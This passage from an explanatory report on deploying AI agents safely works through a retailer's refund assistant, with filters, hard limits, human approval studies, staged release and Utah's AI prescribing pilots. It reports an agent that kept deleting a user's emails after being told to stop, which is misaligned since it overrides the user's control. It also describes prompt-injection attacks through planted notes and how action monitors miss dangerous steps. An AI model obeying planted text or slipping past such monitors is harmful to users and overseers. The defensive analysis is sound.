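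Once the assistant has passed the gate, many of the same cases serve as a regression test, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. The retailer runs it whenever anyone changes the instructions, a tool or a filter, or the AI company updates the model. An instruction to sound warmer, for example, might also make the assistant promise more refunds. Gupta and colleagues describe a similar rule at Nubank, where a new version goes on to a live trial only if it tests at least as well as the current one.

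Small differences between versions are often due to chance. The retailer would need about 7,700 independent conversations with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 1.5 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It could run a few hundred critical cases after every edit and save the full set for larger changes. It should also add recent conversations regularly, since an old set will not cover new products or new kinds of fraud.

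### Whether test results predict behaviour in use

Companies have begun to compare their test results with what happened after release. Gupta and colleagues at Nubank report that, across versions of an agent that helps with card deliveries, scores in simulated conversations correlated strongly with results with customers. In live comparisons with earlier versions, the agent's customer recommendation score rose by 37 percentage points, and the share of cases resolved without staff rose by 29 points. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company itself and cover only a few versions of one product. Customers also saw only the versions that passed the tests, so the comparison cannot show whether the rejected versions would have done badly.

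*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a closer check on Nubank's simulations. It compares 1,000 real conversations from each of four released versions with 250 simulated ones, using five pass-or-fail questions such as whether the agent failed to reissue a card. The comparison does not establish that the simulated bank systems behave like the real ones. The retailer would have the same gap if its dummy payment system always responded instantly.

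The most careful design is in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), which fixed its predictions before any user saw the new versions of a conversational assistant, then checked them against 113 comparisons from eight live experiments. The method scored 81.1 per cent on F1, which penalises both missed differences and false ones, and never predicted a change in the wrong direction. But it predicted engagement (how much people used the assistant), and the retailer's customers might send more messages because the assistant had failed to understand them.

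*ATLAS* (2026) describes a test of a system more like the retailer's. Before releasing an agent, the Chinese services company Meituan replayed 2,000 real requests, with the agents calling live business systems. The new agent scored best in every reported group of measures, including compliance with rules. A human audit and a live experiment agreed with this result, but the evidence covers only one release.

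These studies support using tests to choose between versions on qualities that show up in thousands of conversations. They provide no comparable evidence about rare, severe harms, and ordinary live experiments are usually too small to provide it.

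## Safeguards and experiments on whether they work

Testing cannot rule out rare, severe failures, so the retailer needs safeguards that still work when the model is wrong. These safeguards operate at different points between a customer's message and the final reply.

| Safeguard | Place in the retailer's assistant | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | The assistant deals only with orders, deliveries and returns | Customers ask about scorched heaters anyway |
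| Input filter | A classifier screens messages and delivery notes before the model reads them | It misses unusual wording or blocks an honest customer |
| Grounding | A search adds the relevant part of the returns policy to the model's context | The search finds last year's policy |
| Permissions and identity | A temporary key opens only the logged-in customer's orders | A thief has logged in with a stolen password |
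| Spending and action limits | The payment system rejects refunds above $100 and stops at $5,000 a day | Undeserved refunds below the limits go through |
| Human approval | Staff decide on unusual refunds | They approve without reading |
| Reversible actions | The payment system holds each refund for 24 hours | Nobody notices the mistake in time |
| Output filter | A classifier checks replies before the customer sees them | It passes a polite but dangerous answer |
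| Handover | Staff take over the conversation | The customer gives up waiting |

### Limits that the model cannot override

The retailer could tell the model never to refund more than $100. This makes a larger refund less likely, but the model's context also contains the customer's pleas and anything planted in a delivery note, and the instruction is just one piece of text among them. If the model followed it 99.9 per cent of the time and 1,000 customers a day asked for more than $100, about one a day would get it, and a persistent fraudster would succeed more often.

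A hard limit is a rule in the payment system's code that rejects any refund above $100. The assistant can still send a command for $500, but the code rejects it whatever the conversation contained. The limit is guaranteed to hold as long as the code is correct, every refund passes through it and the assistant cannot change the limit, and engineers can check all three conditions.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who relied on telling an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Software that held every deletion until she clicked a button would have prevented this.

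The guarantee covers only the size of a refund, so an undeserved refund of $60 still goes through. One fraudster could use up the daily cap of $5,000 early in the day with 50 refunds of $100. If the retailer also limited each account to $200 a month, the fraudster would need 25 accounts to reach the daily cap.

Narrowing the task works in a similar way, as long as the retailer removes a capability instead of discouraging its use. An assistant with no tool for changing delivery addresses cannot redirect a parcel. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Answering questions about delivery times fits that description, but using a tool that pays out money and reads home addresses probably does not.

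The retailer may be able to undo some mistakes it cannot prevent. Holding refunds for 24 hours gives staff time to cancel a suspicious batch, although honest customers get their money a day later. The retailer cannot take back a leaked address, so it should spend more on preventing disclosures than on preventing small mistaken refunds.

### Permissions and agent identity

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access that its task requires. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes how early users of agents ignore this old rule. People lend agents their own passwords, so nobody can tell from the records whether the person or the agent acted. Developers also give agents permanent access keys, which work for anyone who finds them in a file or log. NIST wants each agent to have its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it.

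The retailer could enforce its restriction on order lookups by issuing a new key at each login that would open only that customer's orders and expire after 30 minutes. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) goes further and proposes tying an agent's temporary identity to its current code and model. The system would check this identity at every critical operation, so the operator could cut off an altered agent.

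The timing of the check matters too. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support agent with a bought-in scheduling component. The organisation grants the component broad access at start-up and does not check that access again. An attacker takes over the component, uses its stored permissions to reach account functions, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check on each request and a barrier between the agents would have contained the damage.

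Identity controls show which agent is acting and what it may access, but not whether the action is sensible. An assistant with a valid key can still refund the wrong item in an order it is authorised to access. Standards for agents are also unfinished. NIST's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, left open how organisations might identify agents and what information an identity should contain.

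### Grounding answers in sources

Grounding means giving the model relevant documents and telling it to answer from them. When a customer asks how long she has to return a lamp, a search program looks through the retailer's policies and adds the most relevant passage to the model's context. The model can then answer from the current policy instead of from general patterns in its training data.

Both steps can fail. If the search finds the right passage 95 per cent of the time and the model reports it correctly in 98 per cent of those cases, about 93 per cent of answers will correctly report the right passage (0.95 × 0.98). With 2,000 policy questions a day, about 140 answers will lack proper support, though some of them will be correct by luck. The retailer can reduce search failures by deleting old policies and labelling each one with its dates and products, which will probably help more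 than a longer prompt.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends grounding to reduce invented answers, but gives no figure for how much it helps. It also warns that a grounded agent may still draw on what the model learned in training, often without indicating this in the answer. A reply could therefore combine the retailer's 30-day limit with an exception that exists only at other shops.

Citations help only if somebody checks them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Ordinary code can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the policy, but it cannot easily check whether that sentence supports the answer. In refund cases, where code decides whether an item qualifies, grounding should be used only to explain the decision.

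### Filters and their false alarms

Input and output filters are usually classifiers, and they make mistakes in both directions. Suppose ten of the retailer's 10,000 daily conversations are attacks. A filter catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest conversations:

attacks flagged = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alarms = 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

The filter flags about 109 conversations, of which nine are real attacks, or one in 12. If the retailer blocks them all, it turns away 100 honest customers to stop nine attackers. If staff spend three minutes checking each one, the work takes about five and a half hours a day. Either way, the filter misses one attack. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would leave 19 flags, nearly half of them real attacks.

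Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a filter on a programming agent's actions. A fast classifier, set to err toward blocking, first checks each action that could do real damage. If it flags an action, the same model checks it again, using step-by-step reasoning before giving a result.

| Test | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
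| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases where the agent overstepped) | 6.6 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8 per cent | 5.7 per cent |

The slower check removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms but let through more of the dangerous actions. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The retailer's filter could make the same mistake if a customer wrote "just sort this out" and the assistant cancelled the whole order.

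To save computation, the filter exempts reading files and editing within a project from the classifier, and runs the slower reasoning step only on flagged actions. Exempting those actions is safe only if they are harmless, because this filter doesn't check them.

A filter can also get better at catching attacks its developers have not seen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes tests by the safety organisation Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the filter, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protected. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from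 12 to 7 per cent. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary use may differ.

### Combining layers

If two filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks, together they miss 1 per cent (0.10 × 0.10) only if their misses are independent. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first filter misses 100. The second catches 90 of those only if they are no harder for it to detect than the other 900. Attacks that fool one filter often fool another, especially if both were trained on similar examples. If the second filter missed half of the 100, 50 attacks would get through instead of 10.

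Extra layers also add false alarms. If either of two filters can block a conversation and each wrongly flags 1 per cent, the retailer may turn away nearly 200 honest customers a day. If the filters' errors were independent, requiring both to agree would cut the false alarms to about one a day, but they would catch only 81 per cent of attacks.

The retailer gains more by combining safeguards that fail for different reasons. A clever message may fool two language classifiers, but it doesn't affect the payment system's arithmetic. The order in which safeguards run also matters. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies fixed rules that forbid an action before it runs the classifier, so the classifier cannot overrule them.

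### Defences against prompt injection

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because the model receives both its instructions and its data, such as delivery notes, as text. Developers can train the model to ignore commands planted in the data, filter the data before the model reads it, or check the actions the model then takes.

Anthropic combines all three in Claude Code. A classifier scans web pages and files and adds a warning if it finds suspicious text. The filter on actions receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the material the agent has read or the agent's own explanations. Planted text therefore cannot reach this filter directly, and a misled agent's explanations cannot influence it. But without this context, the filter cannot tell whether the agent found an order number in a database or made it up.

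Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test these defences in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks that could have caused fraud or data theft outside the test. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the safeguards on. Without the safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent, so almost all the resistance came from the models themselves, and the test could hardly measure what the safeguards added. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded with full access. OpenAI's automatic reviewer reduced that rate by about 70 per cent, to 5.83 per cent.

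All 720 attempts failed, but they are weaker evidence than 720 independent tests would be because they repeated only 72 scenarios. If the scenarios are the independent cases, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is about 4 per cent. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks to an older Claude model, and attacks tuned to the new models or their filters might succeed more often. The comparison between the two companies is also unreliable, because the test left out the protections in the companies' own browser tools and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterwards.

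Another defence tracks where information came from. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the tool is permitted, so a check on that step alone finds nothing wrong. Their monitor records which files each new file came from and checks that record against the user's original restriction. It blocks the action if the restriction would be broken or if the record is incomplete.

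The monitor detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations in a benchmark. When the monitor could block actions, one agent caused a forbidden effect in 5.0 per cent of cases, down from 43.3 per cent, and completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. The retailer could use a simpler version that sends any refund to staff if it depends on a courier's free text. This would complement OpenAI's advice to reduce such text to fixed labels.

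### Handing a conversation to staff

Staff can protect customers by approving the assistant's actions or by taking over the conversation. A handover suits cases outside the assistant's task, such as the scorched heater, a suspected former partner or a customer who has explained the same problem twice. Where possible, ordinary code should trigger the handover, such as when a message mentions smoke or burning, because a model that has misinterpreted a conversation may fail to hand it over. Customers should also be able to ask for a person at any time.

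A handover to staff protects the customer only if somebody answers. If 3 per cent of the 10,000 daily conversations go to staff and each takes eight minutes, the retailer needs 40 hours of staff time a day. Three people on eight-hour shifts provide only 24. The queue would grow, and a customer with a smoking heater might have to wait while staff deal with a late parcel. The retailer should put safety cases first and immediately send those customers a fixed message telling them to stop using the product.

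The staff member should see the conversation and the order record as well as the assistant's summary. If the summary wrongly describes the customer as outside the return period, a busy staff member may repeat the mistake.

### Over-reliance on wrong advice

Experiments in medicine show that a wrong suggestion can strongly affect a trained person's judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would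 be wrong, so these figures do not estimate how often radiologists make mistakes with a real product.

Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked on six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, which gave one group error-free advice and the other group advice with deliberate errors. About 70 per cent consulted it, and the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

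People who often accept an AI's wrong suggestions do not always do worse than they would have without it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. People who saw the model's suggestions adopted them 77 per cent of the time when they were right and 61 per cent when they were wrong. But on the questions the model got wrong, these people did no worse than people without help, presumably because many of them would have answered incorrectly anyway. To measure the damage from over-reliance, researchers need a comparison group that works without the AI.

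The order in which people see information also matters. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgement. The retailer could ask staff to decide on a disputed refund before showing them the assistant's recommendation.

Showing evidence without the AI's judgement may work better still. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check factual claims, on examples where the AI was unsure. Showing people the AI's overall judgement helped when the AI was right but reduced their accuracy when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence and search results also helped when the AI was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. For a refund, that would mean showing the courier scan and the relevant policy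 without the word "approve" beside them.

A warning about the particular case can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with ChatGPT's advice, which contained serious errors in three of them. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each answer, based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it does not show which one helped. A green light on a wrong answer could also cause over-reliance.

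### How often people catch a bad action

Approving an action is different from taking advice, because the reviewer often has little time and wants to move on. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone does not prove that users are careless. To test for carelessness, an experiment has to plant requests that people ought to reject.

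Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a general study of programming. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

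The testers added little to the classifier. They caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, but would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. Using both together would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, and a person would have had to read every request.

Anthropic made this comparison itself, and the result supported a product change it was about to make. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than an engineer whose company's database was at risk. But the artificial setting is unlikely to fully explain a detection rate as low as 13.6 per cent.

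People also miss deception that does not appear as a permission request. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that the researchers had compromised. Of those who got a single warning at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed something wrong, compared with 20 per cent of those who saw a reminder beside every reply and 25 per cent of those who got an alert that interrupted their work. Participants with technical expertise did slightly worse than the others. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, so the exact rates are uncertain.

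Better information can improve approval decisions. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0 per cent | 91.7 per cent | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3 per cent | 90.0 per cent | 23.4 seconds |
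| Details, original rules and full history | 32.5 per cent | 87.5 per cent | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2 per cent | 85.8 per cent | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the full history was 7.9 percentage points, and its interval included zero. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of unsafe requests. They also knew that their task was to judge requests, and each made only 12 decisions, so they had little time to get tired.

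### Approve everything, or only a few actions

The case for having a person approve every action is that they can object to something no rule anticipated, and that an identifiable person takes responsibility for the decision. Yan's experiment gives this view some support. In it, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request.

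People who approved each action blocked about 60 per cent of the unrequested ones. Another group saw only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on, which included all seven unrequested ones, and blocked 54 per cent of those. The remaining participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40 per cent. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the agent asked for. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. Some of the actions were also harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved.

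The argument against frequent requests is that people stop reading them. NIST compares this to attackers who send repeated login requests until the victim accepts one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak human review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make the action's effect clear, with some reports involving both. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for often making users choose between constant requests and an AI reviewer they have little control over.

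Developers can remove many permission requests without giving an agent more power by running it in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84 per cent. This works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

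Users can also review a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another way of doing the work, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more dangerous actions.

Fewer approval requests do not necessarily make people decide more carefully. In Yan's study, people with standing rules received about 11 requests instead of 18, but approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40 per cent for people asked to approve every action. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands at the start, and this fell to 5 per cent as they became less careful. Fewer requests might prevent that decline, but catching 17 per cent would still be inadequate protection.

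Requiring fewer approvals is still better for the retailer, mainly because bad requests are rare. Suppose the assistant issues 1,000 legitimate refunds a day and attempts one serious fraud. If staff moved from the worst to the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study and behaved like the volunteers, they would stop about 0.3 more frauds a day but wrongly refuse about 58 more customers. At 33 seconds each, the decisions would take more than nine hours a day. Reviewing only the 109 conversations the filter flagged would take about one hour, and one in 12 would be a real attack.

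The retailer should therefore let code handle routine refunds within the hard limits and send staff the flagged, unusual or irreversible cases. The Australian Signals Directorate wants human approval before any high-impact action, and says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval requests should show whether an action can be undone. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish. If a worker has approved 20 refunds in a row, the software should not approve the next ones for her.

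The retailer can test its reviewers by occasionally sending them a fake refund that they should reject, with the payment disabled. If they approve most of these, the approval step is not an effective safeguard, and the retailer should lower the refund limit until it fixes the problem.

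## Pilots and staged release

Tests on past messages and a dummy payment system cannot show how customers will respond to the assistant, or how its safeguards will work together on a busy day. The retailer can learn this only from live use, which exposes people to any faults the tests missed. In a staged release, the retailer gives the assistant to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in, so that those faults harm fewer people.

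### Shadow running and staff pilots

In shadow running, an organisation gives a system real inputs and records its output without using it. For example, when a customer writes about a broken lamp, a support worker answers as usual, while the assistant drafts a reply and a refund decision that the customer never sees. The retailer then compares the assistant's decisions with the worker's and has someone examine the differences, some of which will come from the worker's mistakes.

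Shadow running tests the assistant on current products and frauds, and the only risk to customers is that the AI company receives their messages. However, the customer is replying to the worker. If the assistant would have asked for a photograph and the worker did not, the rest of the conversation is weak evidence of how the assistant would have handled it. Shadow running is therefore best for checking first replies and decisions that depend mainly on the order record. It also cannot reveal the double refund caused by a slow payment system, because the assistant's refund commands are not carried out.

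An internal pilot could reveal that fault. The retailer's staff would use the assistant for their own orders, with real refunds. OpenAI found failures in its long-task model this way in July 2026, after earlier evaluations had missed them. But shop staff know the returns policy and could lose their jobs for making a false claim, so they are a poor guide to how the public will behave.

### Releasing to 5 per cent of traffic

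Next, the retailer could send the assistant 5 per cent of its conversations, or 500 a day, and leave the rest to staff. It should choose the customers at random, because volunteers may be unusually patient with new technology. It should also cut the daily refund cap in proportion, from $5,000 to $250.

Suppose tests put the share of conversations with any kind of mistake at 0.5 per cent, and the retailer wants to know whether the live rate is as high as 1 per cent. The number of conversations it needs is:

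n = [(1.645 × √(0.005 × 0.995) + 0.84 × √(0.01 × 0.99)) / (0.01 − 0.005)]² ≈ 1,600

The 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent in a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rate of 1 per cent. At 500 conversations a day, the trial takes a little over three days. The retailer would expect eight mistakes if the rate were still 0.5 per cent and 16 if it had doubled, so it could pause the release if it counts 13.

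Someone has to grade all 1,600 conversations, because customers will not report every mistake. At two minutes each, a day's 500 conversations take nearly 17 hours to grade. Three days may also be too short, because a trial from Tuesday to Thursday includes no weekend customers, and any trial in October misses the returns that follow Christmas.

Rare failures will usually escape such a trial, as the chances of seeing at least one show:

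| True failure rate | Failures at full traffic | Chance of seeing one in 1,600 conversations | Chance in 30 days at 5 per cent of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day | 80 per cent | Almost 100 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day | 15 per cent | 78 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 10 days | 1.6 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 1 in a million | 1 every 100 days | 0.16 per cent | 1.5 per cent |

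A month's trial with one customer in 20 would probably reveal a failure that happens once a day at full traffic, but would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million disclosure of another customer's data. It may also miss deliberate attacks, because a sentence that triggers refunds is worth little on a forum while so few customers can reach the assistant, and fraudsters may not start looking for one until the full release.

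### Comparing versions at random

Complaints may rise during the trial for a reason unrelated to the assistant, such as a courier strike. A randomised comparison deals with this by assigning some customers to a new version and others to the old one over the same days, so that the strike affects both groups. The retailer should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version. Otherwise, someone who returns to chase a refund could get a different version, and the retailer could not tell which one had caused the problem.

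This takes more data, because the retailer is now estimating two failure rates instead of comparing one with a fixed figure. To detect the same rise from 0.5 to 1 per cent, it needs about 3,700 conversations with each version, which takes just over a week if each version handles 500 a day. The retailer could also compare the assistant with its support staff in this way, which would show whether customers are better off with the assistant.

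### Stop conditions, rollback and model updates

Before the trial, the retailer should write down what will stop it. Some failures should stop it the first time they happen, such as disclosing a stranger's address or telling a customer to keep using a scorched heater. Common mistakes should stop it when they reach a set number, such as the 13 above, even if that happens on the first afternoon. The person on duty needs the authority to stop the trial without calling a meeting.

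Stopping usually means rollback, a return to the previous version or to human staff. OpenAI rolled back an update in April 2025 after it made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The retailer can do the same only if the old instructions still work with the current order database and the AI company still offers the old model, so the retailer should rehearse the switch. Rollback does not undo past harm, so the retailer also needs a list of the customers the faulty version dealt with. Some of them will be waiting for refunds it wrongly promised.

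A model update from the AI company should restart part of this process. If the update arrives after 800 of the 1,600 conversations, the count begins again, because those 800 tested the old system. If it arrives after the full release, the retailer could rerun its regression tests on the updated model, shadow it for a day or two, and give it 5 per cent of traffic before switching everyone over. If staff no longer had to approve certain refunds because the old model handled them well, they should resume approving them until the new model has its own record. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns that once an organisation has adopted a tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it received at first.

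### Utah's acne prescriptions

Another form of staged release keeps the AI system's task the same and gradually loosens human review. Utah is trying this in medicine, under temporary agreements that relax particular state rules for one company at a time. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI there to issue first prescriptions for acne. The system uses photographs of the face and structured medical information, and it can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin. Rules that Utah calls hard stops require it to block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

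*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives somewhat different terms for pilots of this kind.

| Stage | Press account | State's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription |
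| 2 | Physicians review prescriptions after issue, up to the 500th patient | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after issue |
| 3 | Physicians check a sample every week | Auditors check at least 10 per cent every month, and every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the same stages as the press account, except that its second stage covers 500 patients and has daily reviews.

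If physicians found no errors in the first 100 patients, counting one prescription each, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. No errors in the first 500 patients would lower that bound to about 0.6 per cent. Before a system can leave the first stage, the state requires it to miss no hard stops and to reach at least 95 per cent agreement with physicians over hundreds of cases. A system with 15 disagreements in 300 cases would meet the agreement requirement, although its true rate of disagreement could be nearly 8 per cent.

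The final stage is weak at finding rare errors. If the service issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them was dangerous, each month's 10 per cent sample would have a one in ten chance of including it. In a pilot that lasts twelve months, the audit would take ten months on average to find such a case. Until then, the state would depend on patients or pharmacists to report the harm.

The company must tell the state within 24 hours of a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure. Once it reports one, the system can no longer issue prescriptions on its own, and physicians immediately go back to reviewing all of them. This rule combines a stop condition with a rollback, and the retailer could copy it by having staff handle every refund again after one disclosure.

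The terms also limit changes to the service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow the methods in its proposal and requires all parties to sign any amendment. Whether a routine model update needs an amendment depends on how specifically the proposal describes the model.

Utah may soon define human review more strictly. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that the state published on 24 November. Under the draft, review would be "meaningful" only if a licensed provider evaluated each output for the individual patient before it reached them. Only the first of Nolla's stages would meet that definition.

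The available performance figure comes from Nolla, which says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations in real cases before the pilot. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks companies to report publicly every quarter, so a first report on live use would be due around January 2027.

### Live results from an older pilot

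Utah has published results for Doctronic, whose system has been renewing existing prescriptions since January 2026. The system covers about 190 drugs for long-term conditions, and a physician had to approve every renewal during the first phase. When the pilot began, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) quoted a state spokesperson as saying that the system had matched doctors' prescription recommendations in more than 99 per cent of cases. In live use, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals it recommended.

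This does not prove that the system became worse after release. The earlier figure appears to come from a study described in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), where the system's treatment plans aligned with clinicians' in 99 per cent of urgent-care video or telephone consultations. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on blood-pressure tablets. The 99 per cent figure was therefore always weak evidence about renewals, which the pilot measured directly.

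Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal for about 720 of every 1,000 requests and referred the other 280 to a physician. The reviewing physicians wanted more information on about 65 of the 720. They considered about 87 of the 280 referrals overly cautious, a mistake that takes up patients' time but is safer than recommending a renewal too readily.

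A second physician then judged most of the renewals that the first had not approved to be appropriate, which raised the approval rate from 91 to 97 per cent. This procedure could only raise the rate, because nobody rechecked the renewals the first physician had approved. A fairer measure would have two physicians judge the same cases independently and use their rate of disagreement as a baseline for the system's. Utah now asks companies for that baseline. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and were reviewing a recommendation the system had already made, which may have influenced them. The state has begun an independent review.

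The live pilot led Utah to change the rules. Originally, Doctronic could move to the second phase after 250 renewals in total. If those had been spread evenly over ten groups of drugs, each group would have had only 25, and finding no errors in 25 cases puts an upper bound of about 11 per cent on the error rate. Utah now requires 250 renewals within each group before that group can advance, which lowers the bound to 1.2 per cent if there are no errors. It has also removed two drugs from the list.

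About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside red teamers had found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### Who bears the risk

Utah argues that lawmakers wrote most of the rules before the technology existed, and that these supervised pilots can show which ones should change. The state is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, and no prescribing pilot so far has included controlled drugs. Refusing to release a system can also do harm, because some patients who cannot easily see a doctor will go untreated.

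The main objection is that patients bear the medical risk, while the company gains customers and the state gains evidence. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of Doctronic's agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. It argued that renewing a prescription involves clinical judgement about side effects, doses and other drugs. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Mello, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), criticised the limited evidence before launch, the lack of a planned independent evaluation and the company's disclaimer of liability.

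The state has since met some of these objections. It set up a working group with the board, and its agreement with Nolla bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm. Patients can still sue, but compensation comes only after they are injured. The sandbox can cap a company's penalties for breaking state rules, but there is no comparable limit on patients' losses.

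Nolla's patients at least sign up for a service that advertises its use of AI, but the retailer's 500 customers a day would only be looking for a parcel. The retailer can tell them they are in a trial, offer them a person straight away, and begin with delivery questions, where mistakes are easy to fix. Gift recipients would still have no choice, so before the trial begins the retailer should prove that its access restrictions protect their addresses.

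## Monitoring systems after release

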